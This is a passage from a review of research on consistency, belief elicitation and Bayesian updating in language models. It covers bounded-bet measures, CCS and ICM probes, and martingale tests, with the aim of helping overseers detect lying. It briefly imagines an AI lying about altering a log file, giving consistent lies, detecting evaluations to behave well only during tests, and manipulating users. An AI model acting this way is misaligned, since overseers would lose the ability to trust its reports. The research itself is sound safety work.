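| 0.8 and 0.2 | 0.080 | 1.280 | 0 |
| 0.7 and 0.3 | 0.180 | 0.980 | 0 |

Moving only halfway to 0.8 and 0.2 also lowers the forecaster's total error, whether the claim is true or false. Moving to 0.7 and 0.3 also makes her consistent, but raises her total error if the claim is true. The guarantee therefore covers only some ways of becoming more consistent. It applies to her total error rather than to the error in each answer, and only relative to her own earlier credences.

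Babic objects that comparisons between inconsistent reasoners depend too much on luck, because Bayesian updating can make a reasoner less consistent, depending on the evidence she happens to receive. Imagine a doctor who assigns probability 0.1 to a positive test result, 0.08 to a positive result and disease, and 0.04 to a positive result and no disease. The last two should sum to 0.1, but they sum to 0.12. If the test is positive and she divides both by 0.1, she gets 0.8 for disease and 0.4 for no disease, which sum to 1.2 instead of 1. A negative result would have left her with no inconsistency, provided her credences about a negative result were consistent.

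She could also have divided 0.08 by the sum of 0.08 and 0.04, which gives 0.67 for disease instead of 0.8. The two calculations agree for consistent credences but not for hers, so the usual rule doesn't determine what she should believe. De Bona and Staffel (2021), in *Updating Incoherent Credences*, address this by extending the standard betting argument for Bayesian updating. They derive a property that a good updating plan should have, whether or not the reasoner starts out consistent.

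### Bounded bets as a definition of understanding

*Understanding as No-Arbitrage* (Dragonevskiy, 2026) adapts the idea of a limited bettor so that researchers can measure a language model's consistency today. Logical induction limits the bettor's running time, whereas Dragonevskiy limits the number of claims in a single bet and requires a simple rule of inference to connect them. A model understands a set of words to degree (k, ε) if no bet on at most k connected claims guarantees a profit above ε per unit staked. With k = 2, the bettor can use a claim and its negation, or the same claim in two wordings or languages. With k = 3, the bettor can also use rules such as "if A is taller than B and B is taller than C, then A is taller than C".

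Checking with a higher k can reveal faults that are missed with a lower k. For example, if a model gives a probability of 0.5 to each of three mutually exclusive claims, every pair sums to 1, which is acceptable, but all three sum to 1.5. For any fixed k, a computer can check all the bets reasonably quickly, whereas checking full consistency is the NP-complete problem above. Dragonevskiy concludes that any real system can understand only to some degree.

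This definition of "understanding" is better read as a measure of local consistency, because uninformative or false credences can still be consistent. Dragonevskiy accepts that such credences can be consistent and says that knowledge has to come from elsewhere.

One of the paper's theorems concerns models trained only to predict text. Suppose half the training text comes from an author who asserts a claim and half from one who denies it, and the two write in different styles. If a question is phrased in a style that the first author uses 80 per cent of the time and the second 20 per cent, a perfect predictor gives the claim a probability of 0.8. If it is phrased in the opposite style, the predictor gives 0.2. A bettor can buy a ticket on the claim at 20 cents, sell one at 80 and keep 60 cents whether or not the claim is true. (The theorem gives this as the profit per unit staked, but under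 the paper's own limit on stakes it should be half as much.) More data or a larger model wouldn't help, because the predictor is doing what its training rewards. Style is evidence about who wrote a text, but it stops being evidence about the claim when users choose how to phrase their questions. Developers usually train chatbots further after text prediction, so the theorem doesn't prove that finished products have this fault.

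Another theorem limits how fast confidence should fall along a chain of reasoning. If a consistent model assigns 0.99 to its starting claim and to one further premise at each of ten steps, it must assign the conclusion at least 0.89. Dragonevskiy adds that overconfidence in the conclusion creates an opportunity for the bettor, but this holds only where the rules also set a maximum probability for the conclusion. Someone who has seen A and C side by side can consistently be certain that A is taller than C while assigning 0.99 to "A is taller than B" and 0.99 to "B is taller than C".

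### What happened when a bettor trained the models

Dragonevskiy first measured four small open models, having decided in advance to drop the project if the median profit was below 0.05 for all of them. All four medians were 0.024 or less. Dragonevskiy then examined the results more closely, in an analysis labelled as after the fact, and found more inconsistency between formats. When the bettor compared a yes-or-no question in Russian with a true-or-false question in English, the average profit was 0.15 for the smallest model, Qwen2.5-1.5B, and 0.064 for the 7B version. The 7B model was consistent about capital cities, but the median profit was 0.43 on the heights of mountains and 0.48 on the lengths of rivers.

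The next experiments trained Qwen2.5-1.5B with a penalty equal to the bettor's profit on negations and on pairs of formats. In two of the first four runs the model became consistent by giving up on the truth. Credences collapsed to 0.5 in some cases and to extreme values that agreed with each other but not with the facts in others. Dragonevskiy then added a Brier score on claims with known answers and ran ten more. The averages were:

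| | Before training | Trained on facts only | Trained with the penalty and Brier score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Profit on negations (median) | 0.237 | 0.282 | 0.0015 |
| Profit between formats (mean) | 0.097 | 0.116 | 0.041 |
| Accuracy on new facts | 55% | 83% | 85% |
| Accuracy on chains of comparisons | 73% | 94% | 91% |

This is encouraging for the separability test. Compared with training on facts alone, the betting penalty and Brier score made the model much more consistent and left its accuracy about the same. But two accuracy tests are a very narrow measure of general capability, and Dragonevskiy didn't measure deception. With the Brier score alone, profit on negations fell to 0.118 but profit between formats didn't fall, so the penalty was responsible for the improvement between formats.

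The theory predicted that training on bets with two claims would not improve consistency on rules with three. Consistency on "A and B" questions fitted this prediction in the first training experiment, but consistency on chains of comparisons improved in all ten later runs. In a separate experiment, a small neural network replaced the hand-written bettor and had to choose among eight unlabelled opportunities, four real and four decoys. It learned to put 75 per cent of its budget on the real ones, up from about half. This ability matters because nobody could list in advance every related pair of claims in ordinary text, but Dragonevskiy hasn't yet tried the method on such text.

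Training was less stable on the 7B model, where one run in four collapsed to near-chance accuracy on facts. Four later runs with different settings avoided this. Before training, the same model's inconsistency was low partly because it gave nearly every claim a credence close to 0 or 1, even claims about fictional people and objects. A model that does this passes many consistency checks without having sensible credences. The paper has had no outside peer review, and its advance commitments are dated files in Dragonevskiy's own records rather than entries in a public registry.

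## Using consistency to find out what a model takes to be true

The tests so far treat a model's answers as if they all came from a single reasoner. But a language model answers in separate conversations and in whatever role a user gives it, and philosophers disagree about whether it has credences at all. If it does, consistency might help researchers find them, since the things a model takes to be true should mostly fit together. Overseers could then compare what the model takes to be true with what it tells them, and perhaps catch it lying.

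### Whose credences they are

A model playing a doctor in 1750 may say that bloodletting has a 90 per cent chance of curing a fever. In its usual role it may say 1 per cent. The 90 per cent seems to be the doctor's estimate rather than the model's. The 1 per cent may not be the model's own estimate either, because the helpful assistant that users normally meet is arguably also a character, which developers have trained the model to play by default.

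Credences could also belong to a single conversation. If a user mentions that a bridge has closed, the model should assign a high probability to traffic jams in that conversation, but not in others where nobody has mentioned the closure. All the conversations and characters share the trained network, whose internal numbers, or weights, stay the same throughout.

ACCoRD uses separate instances, so it tests whether the network is consistent across conversations. Andrews and Sarkar's single-session run tested consistency only within one conversation, which is much easier to achieve.

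### Whether a model has beliefs at all

Hofweber, Stengel-Eskin and colleagues (2024), in *Are language models rational?*, argue that whether a model ought to be consistent depends on how developers trained it. A false belief is defective, but there is nothing wrong with imagining that you are a chef when you aren't. A pre-trained model has only learned to predict text, and its internal states serve their purpose if they help with that, whether or not they are true. Hofweber and colleagues conclude that such a model has no beliefs, so it isn't irrational when it contradicts itself. But if developers later reward truthful answers, truth becomes part of the purpose of those states. The model can then have beliefs, and these ought to be consistent because inconsistency makes a model less accurate, just as it does a person.

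Herrmann and Levinstein (2024), in *Standards for Belief Representations in LLMs*, warn against inferring how a system works from what its training rewarded. Evolution selected people for having descendants, yet people often track the truth because it helps them survive. A text predictor might likewise track the truth because that helps it predict text. Hofweber and colleagues disagree with this less than they seem to, since they accept that a pre-trained model may contain an accurate picture of the world and deny only that this picture consists of beliefs. An overseer needs to know whether some internal state tracks the truth and affects what the model does, whether or not that state counts as a belief.

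The argument about training matters in practice because most chatbots learned to predict text full of contradictions before their developers rewarded them for being truthful. When such a model contradicts itself, it may be reasoning badly or imitating its training text well, and we can't tell which from its answers alone.

### Turning words into numbers

A language model assigns probabilities to words, but credences are about claims. Hofweber and colleagues propose a way to get from one to the other. Ask the model whether a claim is true, add up the probabilities of all the replies that mean yes, do the same for those that mean no, and calculate

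credence = P(yes) / (P(yes) + P(no)).

If the replies that mean yes have a total probability of 0.48 and those that mean no have 0.12, the credence is 0.48 / (0.48 + 0.12) = 0.8. The formula leaves out the remaining 0.4, which goes to other replies, such as a refusal to answer. The model's credences can still be inconsistent, because a separate question about the opposite claim might give 0.3 instead of 0.2.

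Keeling and Street (2024), in *On the attribution of confidence to large language models*, reject a rule of this kind. Suppose that 0.3 of the remaining 0.4 belongs to the reply "probably". Leaving that reply out seems arbitrary, since it clearly expresses an attitude to the claim, but there is no obvious way to combine its 0.3 with the 0.48 for "yes". Hofweber and colleagues exclude such replies because a model that says "I'm certain" ought to have a high credence, and researchers can't check whether it does if the word "certain" has already helped to set the credence. This is a fair reason, but it doesn't show that 0.8 is the right number for a model that often says "probably".

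Sampling many answers and counting them has a different problem, because the counts depend on temperature, a setting users can adjust to make a model's word choices more or less predictable. Suppose a model gives "yes" a probability of 0.75 and "no" 0.25 at a temperature of 1. At 0.5 it answers "yes" 90 per cent of the time, and at 2 only 63 per cent. The model's credence can't depend on a setting the user chooses. Keeling and Street suggest using a temperature of 1, the usual value in training, and sampling from the model's whole vocabulary. That removes the distortion, but they know of no mechanism that would make the frequencies match the credences even then. Asking the model to state a number doesn't avoid the difficulty, since chance also affects which number it states.

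Keeling and Street conclude that it is plausible but unproven that language models have credences, and that the usual measurements could be generally wrong even if they do. This weakens any inference from the consistency scores in earlier sections to what a model really thinks. The scores still have some use, because contradictory answers are a problem for anyone who relies on a model, whether or not the model has credences.

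Herrmann and Levinstein would look inside the model instead. They set four standards for calling an internal state a belief:

- accuracy: it is mostly right on questions where the model should know the answer
- coherence: it roughly obeys the rules of logic and probability, and doesn't change when someone rewords the claim
- uniformity: researchers can read it in the same way for every subject, from geography to arithmetic
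- use: the model relies on it in deciding what to write.

A state can meet each standard to a greater or lesser degree, and none of them is enough alone. For example, Azaria and Mitchell looked only for accuracy and found a signal inside a model that seemed to separate true sentences from false ones. When Herrmann and Levinstein later added sentences containing "not", accuracy on common facts fell from over 80 per cent to between 40 and 60 per cent, which showed that the signal didn't represent truth.

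### Contrast-consistent search

Contrast-consistent search (CCS) is the best-known attempt to find a model's beliefs by coherence alone. Burns, Ye and colleagues (2022) introduced it in *Discovering Latent Knowledge in Language Models Without Supervision*. They wanted a method that would still work when people can't check the answers and the model has a reason to mislead them.

CCS starts with a yes-or-no question, such as "Are cats mammals?", and writes it out twice, once with the answer "Yes" and once with "No". The model reads both versions, and the researchers record its activations, the numbers that the network computes as it reads. The most obvious difference between the two sets of activations is that one text ends in "Yes" and the other in "No". To remove it, CCS subtracts the average of all the "Yes" versions from each "Yes" version, and does the same for the "No" versions. A small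 separate program called a probe then converts the activations into two probabilities: p⁺ that the "Yes" version is true and p⁻ that the "No" version is true. Nobody tells the probe any correct answers. The researchers adjust it to make the sum of two penalties as small as possible:

consistency penalty = (p⁺ + p⁻ − 1)²

confidence penalty = (the smaller of p⁺ and p⁻)².

If a probe assigns a probability of 0.9 to a statement and 0.2 to its negation, the consistency penalty is 0.01 and the confidence penalty is 0.04. With the consistency penalty alone, a probe could get a perfect score by assigning 0.5 to everything. The confidence penalty prevents this because it is 0.25 when both probabilities are 0.5.

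Burns and colleagues tested CCS on six models and ten datasets, leaving one model out of the averages because it had already been trained on most of the questions. CCS was right 71.2 per cent of the time, compared with 67.2 per cent for the models' own answers after a correction for bias towards one answer. A probe trained on the correct answers reached 83.7 per cent. A CCS probe trained only on Amazon product reviews did about as well on average across all the datasets, which suggests that it had found something more general than whether a review is favourable.

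The most interesting test for safety used a misleading prompt that began with several questions and wrong answers. This reduced the accuracy of one model, UnifiedQA, from 80.4 to 70.9 per cent, while CCS went from 82.1 to 83.8 per cent. The gap could mean that the model represented correct answers that it didn't give, or that the unusual prompt disrupted its answers. The second explanation is plausible because Burns and colleagues saw similar behaviour when the opening answers were correct. They didn't test any model that was trying to deceive.

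CCS also can't tell which of its two groups of answers is true, because the penalties stay the same if the labels "true" and "false" are swapped. The researchers used whichever labelling was more accurate, which requires knowing some answers. They suggest that questions joined by "and" could in principle show which labelling is right. "A and B" is true only if both parts are, whereas if the labels are swapped, it will appear true whenever either part does.

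### A perfect score for tossing a coin

Burns and colleagues assumed that few things inside a model other than truth would be consistent in this way. Farquhar, Varma and colleagues proved in *Challenges with unsupervised LLM knowledge discovery* (2023) that any way of dividing the questions into two groups can get a perfect score. The table shows this for a coin toss, where heads means "Yes".

| Question | Correct answer | Coin | p⁺ | p⁻ | Total penalty |
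|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Is Paris in France? | Yes | Tails | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| Is 9 a prime number? | No | Heads | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Can penguins fly? | No | Tails | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| Is iron a metal? | Yes | Heads | 1 | 0 | 0 |

Half the coin's answers are wrong, but each pair of probabilities consists of a 0 and a 1, so it sums to 1 and expresses complete confidence. A real probe can't output exactly 0 or 1, but the problem remains. If a probe gives 0.9 and 0.2 for a question, swapping the two numbers reverses its answer and leaves both penalties unchanged. Someone could do this for any set of questions. Farquhar and colleagues prove a similar result for a slightly corrected version of the penalties.

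The proofs show only that bad probes with good scores exist. A real probe works from the model's activations, and if those contain no trace of the coin, it can't learn the coin's answers, so CCS might still find the truth in practice. To test this, Farquhar and colleagues asked Chinchilla, a large language model from 2022, whether film reviews were positive or negative, and ended each prompt with a distracting word, either "Banana" or "Shed", chosen at random. Accuracy on the reviews fell to 50 per cent, the same as guessing. Many of the CCS probes had learned to tell "Banana" from "Shed" perfectly.

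Real datasets wouldn't have such words added to them, but they often contain opinions. In another experiment, the prompt described Alice as an expert on film reviews and gave her opinion of each review, with the opinions chosen at random. The probes learned to predict Alice's opinion instead of whether the review was positive. In a third version, the prompt left out her opinion of the text but described her as disliking capitalism and always giving wrong answers about companies. Almost half the CCS probes then predicted Alice's wrong answers about companies, though they were mostly right about other topics.

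A probe in the film experiment could have succeeded just by detecting whether the word "positive" or "negative" appeared twice in the prompt, so Farquhar and colleagues don't claim that the probes had found a character's beliefs. The effect was also weaker in a model trained to follow instructions, and was as clear only when Alice repeated her opinion several times.

The consistency rule may have contributed little even to the original success. In the 2022 study, a standard statistical method that ignores consistency and finds the direction in which the paired activations differ most scored 70.1 per cent, compared with 71.2 per cent for CCS. Farquhar and colleagues found that the two methods also agree on individual questions more often than their accuracy would explain. Both seem to pick up whatever is most prominent in the activations. *Cluster-norm for Unsupervised Probing of Knowledge*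 (2024) similarly argues that subtracting the averages removes the most prominent difference, the "Yes" or "No" at the end, and that CCS then relies on the next most prominent one being knowledge.

Checking more rules would help exclude the simplest distractions. Labels assigned by coin flips would soon break the rule that "A and B" is true only if A is true. The beliefs of a sensible character would still obey it, as would the category "accepted by most scientists", at least roughly. Collin Burns has suggested that there may be few candidates this consistent, so researchers could list them all and pick out the model's own view. Farquhar and colleagues expect a great many, because representing what each political group, religion and famous person believes helps a model predict text from the internet.

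### Labels that predict one another

*Unsupervised Elicitation of Language Models* (Wen, Ankner and colleagues, 2025) introduces internal coherence maximisation (ICM), which looks for a set of true-or-false labels that are consistent and that also let a pre-trained model predict each label from all the others. The paper's example has four claims: lying is more harmless than honesty, cheating on a software test is more harmless than writing correct code, and the reverse of each. Of the 16 ways to label these claims, four are consistent, because exactly one claim in each opposing pair must be true. Only one of those four scores well, because the model's idea of harmlessness puts honesty and correct code on the same side and makes that side more likely to be the harmless one.

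The score for a set of labels is

α × (the sum of the log probabilities of the labels, each given all the others) − (the number of contradictions),

where α sets the balance between the two parts. Trying every possible set would take far too long. ICM starts with about eight random labels, then repeatedly picks an example, gives it the label that the model finds likeliest, and repairs any contradictions. It keeps the change if the score improves, and occasionally if it doesn't, so that it can escape from a bad start. Developers can then train the model on the finished labels.

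The results are much better than those for CCS:

| Task | CCS | ICM | Training on labels from outside |
|---|---|---|---|
| Checking solutions to school mathematics problems | 67.0% | 77.0% | 78.1% (correct labels) |
| Telling facts from common misconceptions | 63.0% | 90.9% | 92.0% (correct labels) |
| Choosing the more helpful and harmless reply | 53.0% | 68.0% | 65.5% (labels from crowd workers) |
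| Guessing which of two blog posts a man wrote | not reported | 79.7% | 80.5% (correct labels) |

People were right only about 60 per cent of the time on the blog posts, so on this task ICM drew out an ability that human labels would have missed. Wen and colleagues also used a version of ICM to train an assistant based on Claude 4 Sonnet. On average, it matched an assistant trained with Anthropic's human labels, doing better on chat and safety and worse on mathematics and coding. Another Anthropic model, rather than people, judged the two assistants.

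The result on misconceptions is the most relevant to belief. Popular errors are also consistent with one another, and a model trained on internet text has learned them well. ICM still found mostly correct labels, so truth must have been easier for the model to follow than popularity on these questions. The test answers may have been in the models' pre-training text. Wen and colleagues can't rule this out for the public benchmarks, but the data for the Claude assistant was not in that model's pre-training text.

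ICM fails when the intended concept isn't prominent in the model. Wen and colleagues imagined someone who prefers any poem that mentions the sun, and used ICM to label which of two poems was better. It did no better than guessing, since nothing in the model's idea of a good poem matches this preference. ICM could fail in the same way on a safety standard that people care about but rarely write down.

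The method can also collapse into labelling everything "true", because each label is then easy to predict from the rest. Without the consistency rule, this happened almost every time on the task of choosing the better reply, but rarely on the misconceptions. Wen and colleagues therefore attribute most of the method's success to mutual prediction and treat consistency as protection against collapse.

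*Self-Improvement as Coherence Optimization* (2026) offers a theory of why such methods work. It uses "coherence" to mean how probable a model's answers are together, not whether they obey the probability axioms. On this account, ICM, debate between models and some older methods all favour sets of answers that are simple to describe using a pre-trained model. This discourages arbitrary labels, such as those assigned by coin flips. But the pre-trained model's measure of simplicity comes from human text, so a mistake that runs through most of that text could count as simpler than the truth.

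In another experiment, Wen and colleagues compared ICM's labels with equally accurate labels whose errors were random. The model performed better with ICM's labels, probably because the errors in them fitted the model's own understanding of the task. If so, the errors that remain after ICM are also consistent with each other, and a consistency check is unlikely to find them.

ICM also lets developers train more useful assistants without paying for human labels. Any developer would want that, so it's unclear whether ICM passes the relative-progress test. CCS reads a model without changing it, so if a method of that kind worked, it would help overseers without making the model more capable.

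### What a consistent story leaves open

As with the World Cup forecasts, an inconsistency shows that at least one answer is wrong but not which one. Suppose an overseer asks an AI whether it changed a log file, whether anyone else could have changed it, and whether it still matches yesterday's copy. If the AI answers "no" to all three, its answers conflict. The overseer can't tell whether the AI lied or made a mistake, but she has a good reason to open the file. If the AI instead says the file matches, its answers are consistent, and she learns nothing until she compares the two copies herself.

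A careful liar would give the second set of answers. Hofweber and colleagues say their definition of credence covers only the beliefs that a model's replies reveal, and doesn't work for a model that has learned to lie. To show that a model is sincere, researchers need evidence of what Herrmann and Levinstein call "use". To get it, researchers could alter the internal state that seems to represent a belief and see whether the model's output changes to match, or compare the model's stated credences with its choices.

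A probe that passes every available test may still detect something other than what the model takes to be true, because researchers can check its accuracy only on settled questions. On those questions, a probe for "true" and a probe for "accepted by the scientific community" would give the same answers. Their answers can differ on unsettled questions, such as whether a new kind of AI is safe to deploy, where overseers most need to know what the model takes to be true.

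## Testing and training models to update by Bayes' rule

An overseer who can't check a model's assessment of a new AI system can still check whether that assessment changes sensibly when test results come in. Most of the consistency checks above compare credences that a model holds at one time, so a model can pass them and still update far too much or too little on evidence. Bayes' rule gives the correct update, but applying it requires knowing how probable the evidence is under each hypothesis. Researchers can't look up these probabilities, called likelihoods, for questions without an answer key, but they can either take them from the model itself or use a test that doesn't need them.

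### Comparing updates with the model's own likelihoods

Imran, Kendiukhov and colleagues (2025), in *Are LLM Belief Updates Consistent with Bayes' Theorem?*, take the likelihoods from the model, as well as the prior and posterior. Suppose a conversation about books reaches the words "My favourite author is". The prior is the probability the model gives to each of "Jane Austen" and "William Shakespeare" as the next words. The posterior is the probability it gives to each name if the speaker has first said that they prefer reading social observers. To get the likelihoods, the researchers put the name before that remark and measure the probability the model gives to the remark after each name. A separate instance of the model produces each number.

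Bayes' rule multiplies the odds by the ratio of the likelihoods, and logarithms turn this into addition. For two names c₁ and c₂ and a remark x,

expected update = ln(P(x | c₁) / P(x | c₂))

observed update = ln(P(c₁ | x) / P(c₂ | x)) − ln(P(c₁) / P(c₂)).

If the model assigns the remark four times as much probability after Austen as after Shakespeare, the expected update is ln 4 = 1.39. If its odds on Austen rise only from 1:2 to 1:1, the observed update is ln 2 = 0.69, half of what its own likelihoods imply. The Bayesian Coherence Coefficient (BCC) is the correlation between expected and observed updates across a dataset.

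GPT-4o generated the dataset, which covers ten categories, such as novelists. Each category has at least five names, twenty remarks and three conversation openings, which gives 6,460 comparisons in total. Imran and colleagues tested five families of models trained only to predict text. The table shows a small and a large model from each family, with size in parameters, the adjustable numbers in a network.

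| Family | Parameters (billions) | BCC | Slope of observed against expected updates | Updates in the expected direction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 | 0.14 → 1.61 | 0.477 → 0.595 | 0.351 → 0.329 | 64.4% → 67.9% |
| Pythia | 0.21 → 12.00 | 0.505 → 0.681 | 0.340 → 0.396 | 63.7% → 73.7% |
| Falcon 3 | 1.67 → 10.31 | 0.594 → 0.688 | 0.295 → 0.352 | 70.4% → 74.3% |
| Llama 3 | 1.24 → 8.03 | 0.658 → 0.739 | 0.381 → 0.457 | 73.8% → 74.7% |
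| Qwen 2.5 | 3.09 → 14.77 | 0.667 → 0.743 | 0.390 → 0.482 | 74.3% → 75.8% |

Larger models updated more consistently, with a correlation of 0.906 between BCC and the logarithm of model size. BCC also rose significantly with scores on four of six common benchmarks, including hard mathematics and graduate-level science. Fluri and colleagues had found no such improvement between GPT-3.5 and GPT-4. Imran and colleagues suspect that the earlier result came from measuring the size of the error, which favours vague models. A model that gives every word the same probability has expected and observed updates of 0, so its error is 0 even though it has learned nothing.

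A correlation has a different limitation, because it ignores how far the model moves. A model that always moved a third as far as Bayes' rule requires would still have a perfect BCC of 1. The slope in the table measures this distance, and it is well below 1 for every model. With the larger Llama model's slope of 0.457, the engineer who should move from 0.3 to 0.63 after a failed test would move only to about 0.45. Imran and colleagues don't know why the models fall short. The shortfall was greater for less probable remarks, and every extra word makes a remark less probable, so part of it may come from long sentences rather than from a general tendency to update too little.

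Even a perfect text predictor might fail this test. The likelihoods come from texts in which the author's name precedes the remark, while the posterior comes from texts in which the remark comes first. People who name a favourite author first may differ from people who first describe their tastes. A model that has learned this difference will violate the equation even if it hasn't misjudged any evidence.

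How well models update is closely linked to their size and benchmark scores. This is discouraging for the separability test, though the models compared differ in many ways at once. The asymmetry test raises another worry. Imran and colleagues point out that a better updater can infer more from subtle cues, which makes it harder to hide from a model that it is being evaluated. A scheming model could use that knowledge to behave well only during tests, while an aligned model has little use for it.

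### What a good reasoner expects of its own future credences

The other test requires no likelihoods. Suppose a forecaster has a credence of 0.7 that a bill will pass, and a committee will report on it tomorrow. A favourable report would raise her credence to 0.9 and an unfavourable one would lower it to 0.5. If she considers the two equally likely, her expected credence tomorrow is 0.5 × 0.9 + 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.7, the same as today's. If an unfavourable report would instead leave her at 0.7, her expected credence tomorrow would be 0.8, and she ought to say 0.8 now. In general, for all the findings E that might turn up,

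P(H) = the sum, over every E, of P(E) × P(H | E).

This is the law of total probability again, applied to what the reasoner might learn. Mathematicians call a sequence with this property a martingale.

A Bayesian can expect her next update to go in a particular direction, as long as the possible changes, weighted by their probabilities, average zero. The rule is often summarised as saying that nobody should be able to predict the direction, which isn't quite right. The forecaster's estimate could have an 80 per cent chance of rising to 0.75 and a 20 per cent chance of falling to 0.5. It will probably rise, but the average is still 0.7. Likewise, an inspector who believes a dam is sound expects another uneventful day to make her slightly surer, and accepts a small chance of a large drop in her confidence.

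Falck, Wang and Holmes applied this test to language models in 2024. According to Kim, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *From Drift to Coherence*, the 2024 study used artificial tasks such as generating random numbers. In such tasks, a model extends a series with its own samples. A Bayesian who gives heads a probability of 0.7 might move to 0.73 after a head and 0.64 after a tail. Since she expects heads 70 per cent of the time, these average out at 0.7. The language models' probabilities drifted instead, and Falck, Wang and Holmes concluded that such models aren't Bayesian in general.

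### Models that talk themselves into their first opinion

He, Shirado and colleagues (2025), in *Martingale Score*, took the test to questions that people might really ask. They look for belief entrenchment, a systematic tendency to update towards the opinion one already has. A model reasons about a question in writing, and a second model, GPT-4o, reads the text and rates from 0 to 1 how strongly it favours a given answer at each stage. The researchers then fit a straight line through the results for many questions:

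change in credence = M × prior credence + constant + error.

The slope M is the Martingale Score. At M = 0.1, answers that start at 0.9 rise by 0.08 more, on average, than answers that start at 0.1. A Bayesian should score about 0. Other models can score 0 too, because the constant absorbs any shift that affects all answers equally. For example, a model that raised every credence by 0.1 would score 0, although its updates are perfectly predictable.

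He and colleagues tested six models, including GPT-4o, DeepSeek R1 and Llama 4 Maverick, on forecasting questions, contested opinions from the Reddit forum ChangeMyView, and whether a conference would accept a scientific paper, given its abstract and reviews. When the models reasoned step by step, 51 of the 54 combinations of model, domain and prompt had a positive score. The average score was 0.037 for forecasts, 0.086 for papers and 0.103 for contested opinions. These scores are for a single step of reasoning, so the effect can build up over a long answer.

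Asking for critical thinking made little difference. The average score was 0.072 with a prompt that encouraged it, 0.075 with no prompt and 0.082 with a prompt that told the model to stick to its first opinion. All three negative scores came from that last prompt, the opposite of what one would expect. When a model debated a copy of itself, no forecast score differed significantly from 0, so debate seemed to help there, but every score for papers was positive.

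On forecasts, higher Martingale Scores went with worse accuracy. Measured by Brier score, a model with a Martingale Score near 0 did slightly better than always answering 0.5, while one at 0.04 did worse. He and colleagues describe the link as causal, but they found it by comparing set-ups and adjusting for the model, the prompt and the method of reasoning. They acknowledge that they didn't demonstrate a link for papers, perhaps because acceptance decisions are noisy.

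The accuracy result matters because a perfect Bayesian can also have a positive score. The rule concerns what a reasoner expects by her own credences, which matches what happens only if those credences are calibrated. Suppose a cautious forecaster gives 0.6 to claims that are true 90 per cent of the time, then sees a test that is right 80 per cent of the time. A positive result takes her to 0.86 and a negative one to 0.27. By her own credences, a positive result has a probability of 0.56, so her expected posterior is 0.6, the same as her prior. In reality she gets a positive result 74 per cent of the time and rises to 0.705 on average. If she is equally cautious about claims she gives 0.4, her credence in those falls on average, and the slope is positive because the evidence is correcting her caution, not because she is entrenched. But this kind of updating should make her more accurate,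 so the poor accuracy of high-scoring models on forecasts suggests that excess caution isn't their problem. There is no such check for contested opinions, where the scores were highest.

Errors in the second model's ratings may also distort the score. Random errors in rating the first opinion would push the score down, because an opinion rated too high will seem to fall afterwards. A bias could push it up, for example if a long argument sounds more committed than a short opening remark even when the tested model's confidence has not risen. He and colleagues found correlations of 0.72 to 0.88 between GPT-4o's ratings and those of other models and two people. This makes large random errors unlikely, but the other raters may share the same bias, and the two people rated only about twenty problems each.

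### Whether thinking should change a credence

In these experiments, the models mostly received no new evidence while they reasoned, but reasoning alone can legitimately change a credence. Someone who has checked only that 2, 3 and 5 don't divide 1,517 can reasonably give a credence of about 0.5 that it is prime, since about half of such numbers are. When she later finds that it is 37 × 41, her credence drops to 0. Over many such numbers, her credence would go to 1 about as often as to 0. If the average change were predictable, she could have corrected her first guess without doing the arithmetic. The martingale test therefore still makes sense for a reasoner who is only thinking, although such a reasoner may need time to learn the pattern.

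Some thinking contains no information about the answer. Kim and colleagues had Llama-3.1-8B answer the same multiple-choice question repeatedly in one list, where it could see its previous answers. The average probability of each option drifted over roughly the first five answers, then settled. When they first put five separately sampled answers in the prompt, most of the drift disappeared. They also trained models with a penalty for drifting, and report that this reduced the drift without making the answers less accurate. This result is encouraging for the separability test, though accuracy on multiple-choice questions is only a small part of general capability.

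A model's average probability can stabilise even if the model still treats its own answers as evidence. Suppose a model gives option B a probability of 0.7, writes down one answer, and then assigns probability 1 to whatever it wrote. Its probability for B ends at 1 in 70 per cent of runs and at 0 in the rest. The average is still 0.7, so the model passes the martingale test even though each run ends in certainty based only on its own answer. Kim and colleagues accept that a stable average is necessary for the martingale property but doesn't prove it. If a model's probability starts at one value and settles at another, it is also unclear which value is its credence.

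### Teaching models to imitate a Bayesian

If models update badly, developers can try to train them to do better. *Bayesian Teaching Enables Probabilistic Reasoning in Large Language Models* (Qiu, Sha and colleagues, 2025) uses a task in which a model acts as a travel agent. In each of five rounds, the model recommends one of three flights, which differ in departure time, length, number of stops and price. It then learns which one the simulated customer wanted. The customer's tastes stay the same throughout, and the model has to infer them from the customer's choices. There are only 624 possible sets of tastes, so a simple program, the Bayesian assistant, can start with equal credence in each set and apply Bayes' rule exactly. After every round, the researchers test both the model and the Bayesian assistant on new flights.

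The Bayesian assistant was right 58 per cent of the time after one round and 81 per cent after five. Most language models hardly improved. Gemma 2 9B stayed at 37 per cent, when guessing would give 33, and GPT-4.1 Mini went from 40 to 42. Llama 3 70B did best of the models, rising from 45 to 58. People went from 39 to 47. *Teaching LLMs to reason like Bayesians* (van Steenkiste and Linzen, 2026) explains that untrained models often use simple rules, such as assuming that everyone wants the cheapest flight.

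Qiu and colleagues then trained three smaller models in two ways. In oracle teaching, a model learned from conversations in which the travel agent always recommended the right flight. In Bayesian teaching, it learned from conversations with the Bayesian assistant, which often guessed wrong in the early rounds. The table gives the percentage of correct recommendations after the last round. The models never trained on hotels or on shopping for real products.

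| Model | Training | Flights | Hotels | Web shopping |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2 9B | None | 37 | 37 | 54 |
| | Oracle | 61 | 53 | 61 |
| | Bayesian | 76 | 66 | 73 |
| Llama 3 8B | None | 38 | 41 | 59 |
| | Oracle | 62 | 56 | 63 |
| | Bayesian | 75 | 65 | 70 |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | None | 37 | 36 | 43 |
| | Oracle | 53 | 48 | 66 |
| | Bayesian | 68 | 59 | 69 |

The Bayesian assistant is a better teacher than the oracle, even though it makes mistakes and the oracle doesn't. Its guesses depend only on what the model can also see, so the model can learn how they follow from the evidence. Suppose a customer has chosen a flight that was both the cheapest and the shortest, and must now choose between a cheap flight and a short one. The oracle picks the cheap one because it has access to the customer's preferences, but nothing in the conversation points to that answer. A model that imitates the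 oracle therefore learns to make confident choices for which it has no grounds.

The transfer to real products is the most promising result, since nobody could write an exact Bayesian program for that task. But guessing a customer's tastes is still far from judging whether a training method is safe. The skill is also dual-use, because a model that quickly learns what someone wants can become better at flattering or manipulating them as well as serving them.

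### What the training changed inside the models

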